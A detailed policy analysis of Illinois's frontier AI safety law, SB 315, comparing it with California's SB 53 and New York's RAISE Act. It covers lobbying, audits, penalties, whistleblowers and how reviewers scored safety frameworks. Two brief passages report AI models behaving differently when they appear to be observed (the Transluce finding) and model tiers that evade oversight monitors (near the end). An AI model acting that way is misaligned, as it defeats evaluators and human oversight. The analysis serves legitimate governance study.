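OpenAI supported a very different bill, SB 3444. According to Fortune (2026), it would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause "intentionally or recklessly". The bill also required a public safety plan but provided no way to enforce that requirement.

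SB 315 passed instead of the stricter SB 3312, which went back to the Senate's Assignments committee the day after the Senate vote. Daniel Didech had introduced the stricter bill in the House as HB 4705, according to the Illinois General Assembly's copy. He then became the House sponsor of SB 315, which has no rule against unreasonable risk.

SB 315 draws on California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The framework and most of the disclosure duties come from SB 53. The 72-hour deadline, the $3 million penalty cap for repeat violations, the disclosure statement and the fee closely match New York's text and are absent from SB 53. SB 315's audit duty is in neither law, but it may come from the original version of the RAISE Act or from SB 3261.

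### Who wanted the laws to match

OpenAI argued most persistently for matching state laws. In August 2025, while California legislators were still debating SB 53, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom asking California to align its rules with national and global standards. It warned of a patchwork of state laws and suggested that similar rules could have cost the United States the Space Race. Dougherty reported that in April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead in "advancing aligned frameworks".

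OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, argues that states should pass matching laws until these amount to a national standard. He argues that differing laws are hard for regulators to enforce and use up money that companies could spend on safety. He also thinks states should leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

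Lehane lists independent audits among the core elements on which states should align, although neither California nor New York requires them. So OpenAI can evidently accept some differences between state laws, at least when it regards an additional duty as reasonable.

OpenAI's earlier support for SB 3444 fits less well with this position. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Lehane has since called the company's blanket support for that bill an oversight and said that OpenAI never supported its liability shield. That explanation is odd because much of the bill concerned liability.

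KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, which OpenAI opposed. Anthropic also says it was the first AI laboratory to support SB 315, according to WIRED.

The sponsors used a text that other states had already passed because they wanted to create a national standard without Congress. Dougherty reported lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois have about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market, which they considered enough to set that standard. CNHI also reported that lawmakers were pursuing this goal "at the urging of industry lobbyists".

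The 40 percent figure probably matters less than the sponsors suggest. California had already required the largest developers to publish frameworks, which people everywhere can read. A third law with the same text mostly adds another attorney general who can sue when a company breaks its promises. SB 315 changes what companies must do only where it differs from California's law.

Trade groups disliked those parts. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, told legislators that the audit violated the principle of "three states all following the same framework". CNHI also quoted him calling it an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. The cost argument is weak for now, because only developers with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit. Kudon made a better argument that $500 million will become less remarkable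 as AI companies grow, and that small companies adapting large open models could fall within the definition of a frontier developer.

Others want states to diverge more. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the accountability in the Illinois law "real, if modest" and urges other states to set substantive standards for an adequate framework. It predicts that either a patchwork of state laws or a de facto national standard would eventually push the federal government to pass a strong law.

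Writing three different frameworks would cost developers money without making anyone safer, so it makes sense for the framework requirements to match. But Illinois legislators also copied California's unclear phrases, such as "unreleased model weights", which they could have defined in a sentence without requiring companies to write a separate framework.

### The two texts compared

| Subject | California SB 53 | Illinois Act |
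|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, affiliates included | Same |
| Framework: content | Ten topics | Same ten topics |
| Framework: start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2028 |
| Framework: review | At least once per year | Same |
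| Framework: material change | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | Same |
| Transparency report: basic facts | Seven items, from every frontier developer | Same |
| Transparency report: risk summaries | Four items, from large developers, in any format | Same four items, in a machine-readable format |
| Internal-use summary | To Cal OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | To the Agency, with the same default |
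| Choosing another schedule | The developer specifies it and notifies Cal OES | The developer specifies it and notifies the Agency and the Attorney General, "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency" |
| False or misleading statements | Prohibited, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | Same |
| Redactions | Only where necessary; describe them and keep the full text for five years | Same |

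Many of the differences in the shared clauses are trivial, such as "website" in Illinois and "internet website" in California. A company can therefore use one framework in both states, but breaking a promise in it could violate both laws. From 2028, when Illinois and New York will also require frameworks, a company could be fined up to $1 million in each of the three states for a single broken promise, even if it is a first violation.

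An Illinois court might well follow a California court's interpretation of "unreleased" or "approaches", though it would not have to. California's legislators wrote in their findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary because some developers' voluntary reports were inadequate. California's attorney general could cite that sentence against a vague framework. Illinois judges will have no such findings to consult, because the General Assembly enacted SB 315 without them, although SB 3261 had contained nearly identical ones.

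New York legislators used stronger language for the framework itself. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, whereas Illinois kept California's "describes how" and "approaches". Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* concludes that the change of verb may make no practical difference, though "handles" might modestly suggest that a developer should describe what it actually does. It does not discuss "in detail", which seems the more important change because it gives New York a basis for rejecting a framework that mentions every topic without explaining any.

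SB 3261 also included the phrase "in detail", so a developer could argue that Illinois legislators considered it and chose to leave it out of SB 315. This may not matter much while New York's law is in force, because a company that publishes one framework for all three states must make it detailed enough for New York and must then comply with it in Illinois.

The two states define "frontier developer" slightly differently. California's definition covers anyone who "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations, and Illinois omitted the words "intends to use." Suppose a company is 4×10^25 operations into a training run that it plans to continue to 2×10^26. It is clearly a frontier developer in California. In Illinois, its status depends on whether a company can start training a "frontier model" before the model has passed 10^26. A company probably can, because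 otherwise the words "initiates the training of" would have almost no effect.

Illinois also doesn't count sharing a model as deployment if the sharing is mainly for "researching" the model, while California excludes only sharing for development or evaluation. Lending a model to a university for a study of how it represents language might therefore require a transparency report in California but not in Illinois.

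### Where the disclosure duties differ

The two-year gap between the framework dates matters most for a company that crosses the revenue threshold late. A developer that first qualifies in January 2027 immediately needs a framework under California and New York law, but Illinois cannot penalize it before 2028 for lacking one.

Neither California nor New York has the machine-readable rule. On the schedule for internal-use summaries, New York's text helps explain the ambiguous Illinois phrase "agreed upon by the Agency". Under New York's law, a developer may use a schedule it has "requested" if the state office agrees. Under California's, the developer specifies its schedule without needing anyone's agreement.

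Illinois combined California's "specified" with New York's "agreed upon", and the two do not fit together well. In New York, the purpose of "agreed upon" is to require approval of the schedule, which supports the view that the Illinois Agency must approve the schedule itself and not only updates to it. A developer could reply that Illinois legislators could have used "requested" but chose "specified", but the Agency would probably win that argument.

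Suppose a developer sends summaries to California every six months. If the Agency rejects that schedule, the developer must prepare four a year for Illinois. It could still send California only two, but sending all four to both states would be simpler.

The requirement to notify the Attorney General is useful because only the Attorney General can sue over a missing summary, and the schedule shows when each summary is due. The Attorney General would still have to ask the Agency whether a summary had arrived.

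As in California, the power to share reports under Illinois SB 315 covers critical safety incidents but not internal-use summaries. New York lets the state office pass these summaries to other government bodies. SB 3261 had a similar rule, but SB 315 left it out.

### The surrounding differences

Outside the framework and disclosure duties, the main differences are these:

- Illinois requires a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028, and California requires none.
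- California caps penalties at $1 million per violation; Illinois has the same cap for a first violation but allows up to $3 million for each later one.
- A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it in California, and 72 hours after having good reason to believe it occurred in Illinois.
- Illinois requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the Agency's costs, and California requires neither.
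- California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, and Illinois has no equivalent review.
- A recognized federal rule can replace only the incident-reporting section in California, but potentially the whole Act in Illinois.

Illinois brought back the audit and the 72-hour deadline, which California had abandoned after SB 1047. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates of both earlier laws had failed to secure audits.

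California's yearly review could gradually make the matching laws diverge. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, the day the Illinois Act takes effect. If California's legislature then raised the threshold to 10^27 operations, its law would no longer cover a company whose largest model took 3×10^26 operations to train, but the Illinois Act still would. SB 3312 would have assigned a similar review to an Illinois department. Under SB 315, the Agency can recommend changes in its annual report, but the first report is not due until 2029, and the Agency does not have to examine the definitions. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) is therefore too general when it describes the thresholds in these laws as "subject to annual evaluation".

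The laws could also diverge if California strengthens SB 53, as OpenAI asked it to do in August. Illinois would then have copied an older version, and its legislators would have to decide whether to adopt the same changes. Forkast interpreted OpenAI's support for further California rules as an attempt to make that state's framework the national standard.

The whistleblower rules in both laws require an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors, in nearly the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine describes these as improvements on California, which gives Illinois too much credit. California is stronger in some respects. Its whistleblower chapter covers dangers from foundation models below the computing threshold, lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins, and can require the employer to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that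 it had an independent reason for its action. The Illinois Act has none of these provisions, although the state's general Whistleblower Act still applies. Illinois does add the Agency to the places where an employee can safely report a danger.

### What a company that follows SB 53 would have to change

Latham & Watkins expect that existing compliance programs will need only "modest adjustments" apart from the audit. That seems right for a company that already has a California framework, publishes risk summaries in its system cards and reports to Cal OES every three months. It would still have a fair number of small jobs to do:

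| Task | When | Change from California practice |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement and fee | January 1, 2027 | File a new statement, renew it yearly and pay a share of the Agency's costs |
| Incident procedure | January 1, 2027 | Report within 72 hours to both the Agency and the Attorney General |
| Employee notices and contracts | January 1, 2027 | Protect reports to the Agency and the Illinois Attorney General |
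| Internal-use summaries | Probably from early 2027 | Send them to the Agency too, and seek its agreement to any schedule other than every three months |
| Risk summaries for new models | 2027 or 2028, depending on how a court reads the Act | Add a machine-readable version |
| Framework | January 1, 2028 | Check that the California text also works for Illinois |
| Audit | From 2028 | Hire an independent auditor and keep evidence of compliance |

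The disclosure statement takes more work for a private company than for a public one. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of at least 50 percent, so its list may be empty.

The Act does not specify how to divide the Agency's costs. If running the scheme cost $3 million a year and six companies shared it equally, each would pay $500,000. Dividing the cost by revenue would give very different figures. Either way, the fee would be a small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

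The incident deadline requires a bigger change in how staff work. If a company's engineers have enough evidence at noon on a Monday to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, the Illinois report is due by noon on Thursday. California's rule would give the company another week and a half to investigate before reporting. To meet the Illinois deadline, the company's lawyers would need to be available within hours, and its engineers would need to know when to call them. The sensible course is to send both states a short report by Thursday and correct it later, which both laws allow.

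The framework may need only small edits. For example, if it mentions only California's 15-day deadline, the company should add Illinois's shorter one. The company should also state which document serves as its Illinois framework, especially if, like OpenAI, it has more than one safety policy.

From January 1, 2027, New York, like Illinois, will require 72-hour reports, a disclosure statement, payment of a share of the state's costs and official agreement to an unusual reporting schedule. For a company covered by all three laws, the duties that only Illinois adds are mainly the audit, the machine-readable summaries, the extra notices to the Attorney General and the yearly renewal of the disclosure statement, which New York requires only every two years.

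The audit will probably do the most to change how the company treats the framework it wrote for California. SB 53 requires no particular paperwork for a promise to review safeguards before every release, but an Illinois auditor will want to see who carried out each review, when, and what they concluded. If the records are missing or show that the company skipped a review, the auditor must describe any material deviation in a report that the company has to publish. The attorneys general of California and New York can also read that report, and the company will usually have made the same promise under their laws.

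## Who checks compliance, and what happens to a developer that fails?

From 2028, each large frontier developer will choose and pay a private auditor to check its compliance once a year. If the audit or other evidence reveals a violation, only the Illinois Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, which are small compared with what these companies earn.

### The yearly audit

Section 10(d) requires a large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A developer that first qualifies on January 1, 2029, therefore has no audit duty until April 1 of that year.

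The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If a developer hires an auditor in January 2028 and receives the report in March 2029, it is unclear whether the developer has broken any rule, because "annually" applies to hiring the auditor. The penalties section does cover a failure "to have a third party perform" the audit, which would help the Attorney General in a case against a developer whose audit never ended.

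Two rules protect the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment, or its size, depend on the results. An audit firm that owns shares in a developer therefore cannot audit it, and a developer cannot offer a bonus for a clean report. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether a firm could audit a developer that also pays it large fees for tax advice.

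The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out evaluators that do other significant business with the company they evaluate. The letter concerns outsiders who work inside AI companies, but the same reasoning applies to a yearly auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised a related concern about firms that review safety controls they helped design. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in strict qualifications. The Act does not expressly exclude firms that helped design the controls they review, but it requires the audit report to describe any conflicts of interest among the audit staff and how the auditor manages them.

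An auditor with no other ties to the developer may still be lenient to win next year's contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Illinois adopted neither measure. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points to reputation as a safeguard because the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on Enron's books, but the risk of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving them.

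The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. In committee, John Curran worried about a next-door neighbor doing the audit, which this requirement would prevent unless the neighbor had such experience. But an auditor needs no license, and no state body approves the developer's choice.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Section 10(d) does not mention interviews. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents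 are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors "need access to people, primarily". An auditor could probably insist on interviews anyway, because internal controls are hard to assess without talking to the staff who operate them.

The audit report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
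- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge and given them real authority;
- the names of the audit staff, and how the auditor handles conflicts of interest;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The word "substantially" gives the auditor some discretion. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to get an outside test before every release, then skips the test for one release out of ten. One auditor might find substantial compliance and list the missed test as a deviation, while another might find that the developer had not substantially complied because the untested model was the most dangerous of the ten. Neither conclusion binds the Attorney General, who can seek a penalty for any failure to comply with the framework, substantial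 or not.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a high-level summary, and send the redacted copy to the Agency and the Attorney General. The developer may not redact material to avoid embarrassment. Still, Krywko reports that Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, was wary of a similar promise from Anthropic's chief executive, who proposed in September to let outside evaluators publish their findings with some redactions. Edwards expects redactions to become "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The developer writes the summary itself, but hiding a serious finding would risk breaking the ban on misleading statements.

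An auditor who discovers an urgent danger has no duty under the Act to warn the state, and the developer may impose confidentiality requirements.

### Compliance, not safety

The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section covers the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. Incident reporting, the disclosure statement and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit does not include them. Law firms describe the scope differently. Latham & Watkins and Levi and colleagues refer to an audit of compliance with the whole Act, which is broader than the text supports, while Wilson Sonsini mentions only the framework requirements, which is narrower.

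The audit may be most useful for checking the internal-use summaries against the underlying assessments. Suppose an auditor finds records of eleven assessments of internal use during 2028, but the developer's four summaries cover only nine. The auditor should report the two omissions as a deviation, since only an employee would otherwise be likely to notice them.

The Act does not require the auditor to test a model or decide whether it is safe enough to release, so a developer with a weak framework can still get a clean report. McDonald Hopkins calls the audits "safety audits of covered AI systems", which suggests more than the Act requires.

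The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights treats this modest scope as an answer to critics, since experts still disagree about how to measure safety. Recent research supports that view. Krywko reports that in August the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. An auditor certifying that a model was safe would have to allow for this, but an auditor checking whether the company ran the tests it promised would not.

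The center also warns that nobody can meaningfully audit vague commitments of the kind that several companies' frameworks contain.

### Are there enough auditors?

In May 2026 the trade association NetChoice (2026) told an Illinois House committee that developers could not comply with the audit requirement, because frontier AI safety had no recognized auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods. It asked legislators to remove the requirement, or at least study its feasibility first. NetChoice also criticized the phrase "unreasonable catastrophic risk", which appeared in the stricter SB 3261 but is not in the enacted law.

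The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but, as NetChoice pointed out, the field has not agreed on any for frontier AI safety. Much of the audit is still ordinary work. An accountant knows how to check whether a committee met before each release and recorded its decision. Checking whether a company ran the hacking test it had promised is harder and takes a specialist.

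Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, told WIRED that companies could hire one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) or a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, such as METR, Transluce or AVERI. The accounting firms sell large companies many other services, and the research groups are small. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. AVERI may not be available, because its founder, Brundage, wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the group is not "trying to be the auditors exactly", though it plans some pilot audits.

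Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. That makes sense for judging a model's safety but seems excessive for the Illinois audit. Latham & Watkins suggests that firms experienced in cybersecurity audits might learn enough about frontier models by 2028.

California has gone furthest in trying to organize the auditing profession. Governor Newsom signed two bills on September 9, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One of them, SB 813, sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations to assess AI systems. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary and says working groups will help identify safety standards. But amendments in August removed a planned state commission and the provisions for minimum safety standards, according to BSA, a software trade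 group that welcomed the change. The law may therefore lead to more auditors without creating the official standard that NetChoice found missing.

The other bill, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from carrying out covered audits from that date. Illinois audits start a year earlier. Xinhua reports that a covered audit is one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with "state law". It is unclear whether that includes another state's law, but an auditor with clients in California would be wise to register. According to the Transparency Coalition, Virginia's legislature directed a commission to recommend a licensing system, and a bill could follow in early 2027.

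The largest new source of demand for auditors is a voluntary agreement with the White House. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Like the Illinois law, the agreement sets no deadline for finishing the work. Desai points out that the September accord behind it does not define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires. Even so, if the companies keep their promise, most of those likely to need an Illinois audit will have an auditor a year early. They could use the time for the trial audit that Levi and colleagues recommend.

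Accountants are also preparing. Desai describes a joint service from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines SOC 2, a common examination of how a company protects data, with quarterly technical tests. The service does not cover catastrophic risk, but it gives accountants practice working with people who test AI.

Illinois needs auditors for perhaps five to eight companies, so finding enough auditors should be less of a problem than ensuring their quality. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the auditors of American public companies. Illinois has no such body, and the Act's penalties do not apply to careless auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that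 a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A developer could show customers or a jury a clean report from a weak auditor. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the Agency publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves. The guidance would not be binding, but it would make a very thin audit harder to defend.

### False and misleading statements

Section 10(f) bars every frontier developer from statements that are materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks its models pose or its management of those risks. It also prohibits a large frontier developer from making such a statement about how it implements or complies with its framework. Neither ban is limited to published documents, so a developer could violate them in an interview, a sales presentation or a letter to the Agency.

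Both bans have an exception for a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. If an executive sincerely tells reporters that a model is harmless without asking the staff who tested it, the statement was probably made in good faith but was not reasonable.

Suppose a developer announces that an outside laboratory found no serious weapons risk in its new model, even though the developer has read the laboratory's report that the model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The announcement breaks the ban because it is false, concerns catastrophic risk and would matter to almost any reader.

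Now suppose the laboratory spent a month on competent tests and found no serious risk. The developer reported this and said its safeguards would prevent the model from giving the same instructions. Two months later, a researcher finds a prompt that gets the model to give them. The claim about the safeguards was wrong, but the exception should protect the developer. That protection would not cover repeating the claim after the developer learned of the prompt.

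### Employees as a source of evidence

The nerve-agent case would be hard to prove without the laboratory's report, and the developer's employees are the people most likely to know about such a report. Section 20 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who disclose certain information to the Agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees can also use the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline.

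An employee could reveal what an audit might miss, such as an assessment that managers never showed the auditor. But SB 315's own whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but a sales manager who sees a colleague rewrite a test result probably does not, and neither does the outside auditor. Other employees must rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. According to McDonald Hopkins, SB 315 also amends that act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations.

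Section 25 does not list retaliation among the failures it punishes, and the Act gives nobody a private right to sue over a violation. In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation themselves, according to Wilson Sonsini. An Illinois employee would have to use the general Whistleblower Act or another law.

The General Assembly also seems to have made a drafting mistake. The enrolled text exempts from public records requests any covered employee report "made under Section 30", but Section 30 concerns duties under other laws, and Section 20 covers whistleblower reports. A court would probably correct the error, but employees can't be certain that their reports are exempt.

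### What the Attorney General can punish

Section 25 allows civil penalties for five failures by a large frontier developer:

- failing to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires;
- making a false or misleading statement that breaks Section 10(f);
- failing to have the independent audit performed;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

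The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. NetChoice's warning that a company could be fined up to $3 million for missing its first audit was therefore wrong for a company with no earlier violation.

The Act does not explain how to count violations. If a developer misses all four internal-use summaries in a year, a court could treat the first as a first violation and the other three as subsequent ones, for a maximum of $1 million + 3 × $3 million = $10 million. If a violation is "subsequent" only once a court has penalized an earlier one, the maximum is 4 × $1 million = $4 million. If the whole year counts as one continuing violation, the maximum is $1 million.

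The money from these penalties goes into a fund run by the Attorney General's office. Section 25 applies only to large frontier developers, which leaves some duties without a penalty for everyone else:

| Duty | Who owes it | Penalty under Section 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report: basic facts | Every frontier developer | Large developers only |
| Incident reports | Every frontier developer | Large developers only |
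| No false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Large developers only |
| No retaliation against covered employees | Every frontier developer | None |
| Framework, internal-use summaries and audit | Large frontier developers | Yes |
| Disclosure statement and fee | Large frontier developers | Unclear, but the Agency can impose its own penalties |

A start-up with $5 billion from investors and almost no sales could therefore lie about its frontier model's catastrophic risks without facing a fine under the Act, though the Attorney General might be able to use another law, such as one against consumer fraud.

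The Agency's own penalty, imposed after notice and a hearing, is $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. The Agency can also collect any unpaid fee.

### Do fines of this size deter?

The $1 million cap for a first violation is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer, and the $3 million cap is 0.6 percent. Leading developers now earn many times that threshold, and the $1 million cap is only 0.005 percent of a yearly revenue of $20 billion.

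Suppose such a company has promised to wait for an outside laboratory to confirm its safeguards, but releasing a model three weeks early would bring in an extra $30 million in profit. Even if it were sure to pay the maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, it would come out $29 million ahead. California's vetoed SB 1047 set its cap at 10 percent of a model's computing cost, which would have allowed a $40 million fine for a model that used $400 million of computing, more than the early release would have earned. NetChoice argued that the Illinois penalties, together with uncertain audit rules, would discourage investment. The uncertainty might, but fines this small would hardly deter investors.

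The fine is only one of the consequences of getting caught. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation. The law firm also expects good audits to increase the confidence of customers and investors, and a bad audit would presumably reduce it. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers might well avoid the one whose auditor found that it had skipped safety tests.

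Other laws could cost a developer far more than the Act's penalties. Section 30 preserves all existing legal duties and remedies, so someone injured by a model cannot sue under the Act but could still sue for negligence. An audit report showing that the developer had skipped a promised test would be useful evidence. Damages for dozens of deaths could exceed the penalty caps many times over. Investors in a publicly traded developer might also sue over misleading statements about its compliance.

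These pressures work better against some violations than others. A negligence suit requires an injury, so it does little about a dangerous shortcut that causes no harm. Customers and investors can react only to violations they hear about. Anyone who looked at the company's website would notice a missing framework, and the fine would probably worry the company less than the other consequences. But the public would have no way to know about a missing internal-use summary unless the auditor reported it or an employee spoke up. A developer that expected neither would have little to fear from a fine capped at $1 million.

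## What has California's experience shown about duties of this kind?

California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks since January 1, 2026. In the first eleven months, the leading American developers had frameworks online, outside reviewers rated most of them poorly, and a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. The state's Attorney General does not appear to have sued anyone, and the public has learned almost nothing about the confidential reports.

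### Which frameworks developers published

SB 53 mostly made an existing practice compulsory. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had already published or announced a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research group SaferAI, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them. It also names six companies, including the French developer Mistral, that had voluntarily promised a framework at the Seoul summit but never published one.

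Anthropic wrote a new document for California, the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which it announced in December 2025. The framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic kept its older *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary policy.

OpenAI also wrote a new document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), but did not publish it until May 28, almost five months after the law took effect. OpenAI may still have had a framework in the meantime, because its *Preparedness Framework* was already online and SB 53 defines a framework by its content. But the older document fits the law poorly. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 500 people would far exceed California's threshold but fall short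 of OpenAI's, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI seem to have built on their existing frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that these three, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's update added internal deployment, which SB 53 requires a framework to cover. It is less clear which document each of the three relies on in California.

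A company can reasonably defend keeping a voluntary policy separate from its compliance document. If every sentence could lead to a fine of up to $1 million, the company would write fewer ambitious ones, so the voluntary policy may contain promises it would not otherwise make. But the strongest promises will then be the hardest for the state to enforce. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, calls Anthropic's compliance document "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy and says that it attaches no binding mitigations to its risk tiers. The Midas Project campaigns on this issue, but SaferAI also judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive and therefore chose to score that document.

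Anthropic wrote in December that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it dropped the unilateral commitments to pause that had been in its voluntary policy. Anthropic was open about the change, but SB 53 probably did not require it to be.

Illinois can expect to receive the same documents in 2028, perhaps with a sentence added to name the Act.

### How reviewers scored them

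SaferAI's study is the most detailed assessment so far. Its researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

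The median score among the 12 companies was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that copied the best answer given on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could triple their scores by using answers that others had already given.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used a looser method. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and a panel of seven experts gave letter grades in six areas, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no safety framework, got an F in the area covering frameworks. The table shows the companies most likely to fall under the California and Illinois laws, plus Amazon.

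| Developer | SaferAI, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2026 (safety frameworks) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not assessed |
| Amazon | 18% | Not assessed |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two assessments nearly agree on the order, which is some reason to trust it. They disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind because SaferAI scored only the text and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

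Neither assessment measures compliance with SB 53. A framework that scores 16 percent against nuclear industry standards may still describe an approach to all ten topics, which is all the law requires. SaferAI mostly read documents that predate the law, and Anthropic would probably have scored lower if SaferAI had read its compliance document instead. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. The institute's panel did its grading after SB 53 took effect, but OpenAI had published its new framework only six days before the cutoff for evidence.

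Many of SaferAI's criteria do correspond to topics that SB 53 and the Illinois Act both require, so the study gives a fair idea of which ones companies answer worst:

| Required topic | What SaferAI found in the 12 frameworks |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Eight companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds |
| Mitigations | No company scored above 10% for measurable targets, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks |
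| Review before deployment | Four companies scored 50% for promising to stop if safeguards fall short; the other eight scored 25% or less |
| Outside assessment | Only OpenAI and G42 described an outside check of safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional |
| Security of model weights | Scores for security measures ran from 0% (xAI and Naver) to 74% (Amazon) |
| Internal governance | Seven companies scored 0% for internal audit |
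| Models that get around oversight | The median score for measures against loss of control was 6% |

Safeguards against loss of control were the weakest of those SaferAI scored, partly because nobody yet knows how to demonstrate that a very capable model will stay under control, and most companies described research they hoped to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same weakness. It sets out three tiers for loss of control. At the second, a model can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. But OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory" except where they concern AI that improves itself, and says they may change substantially.

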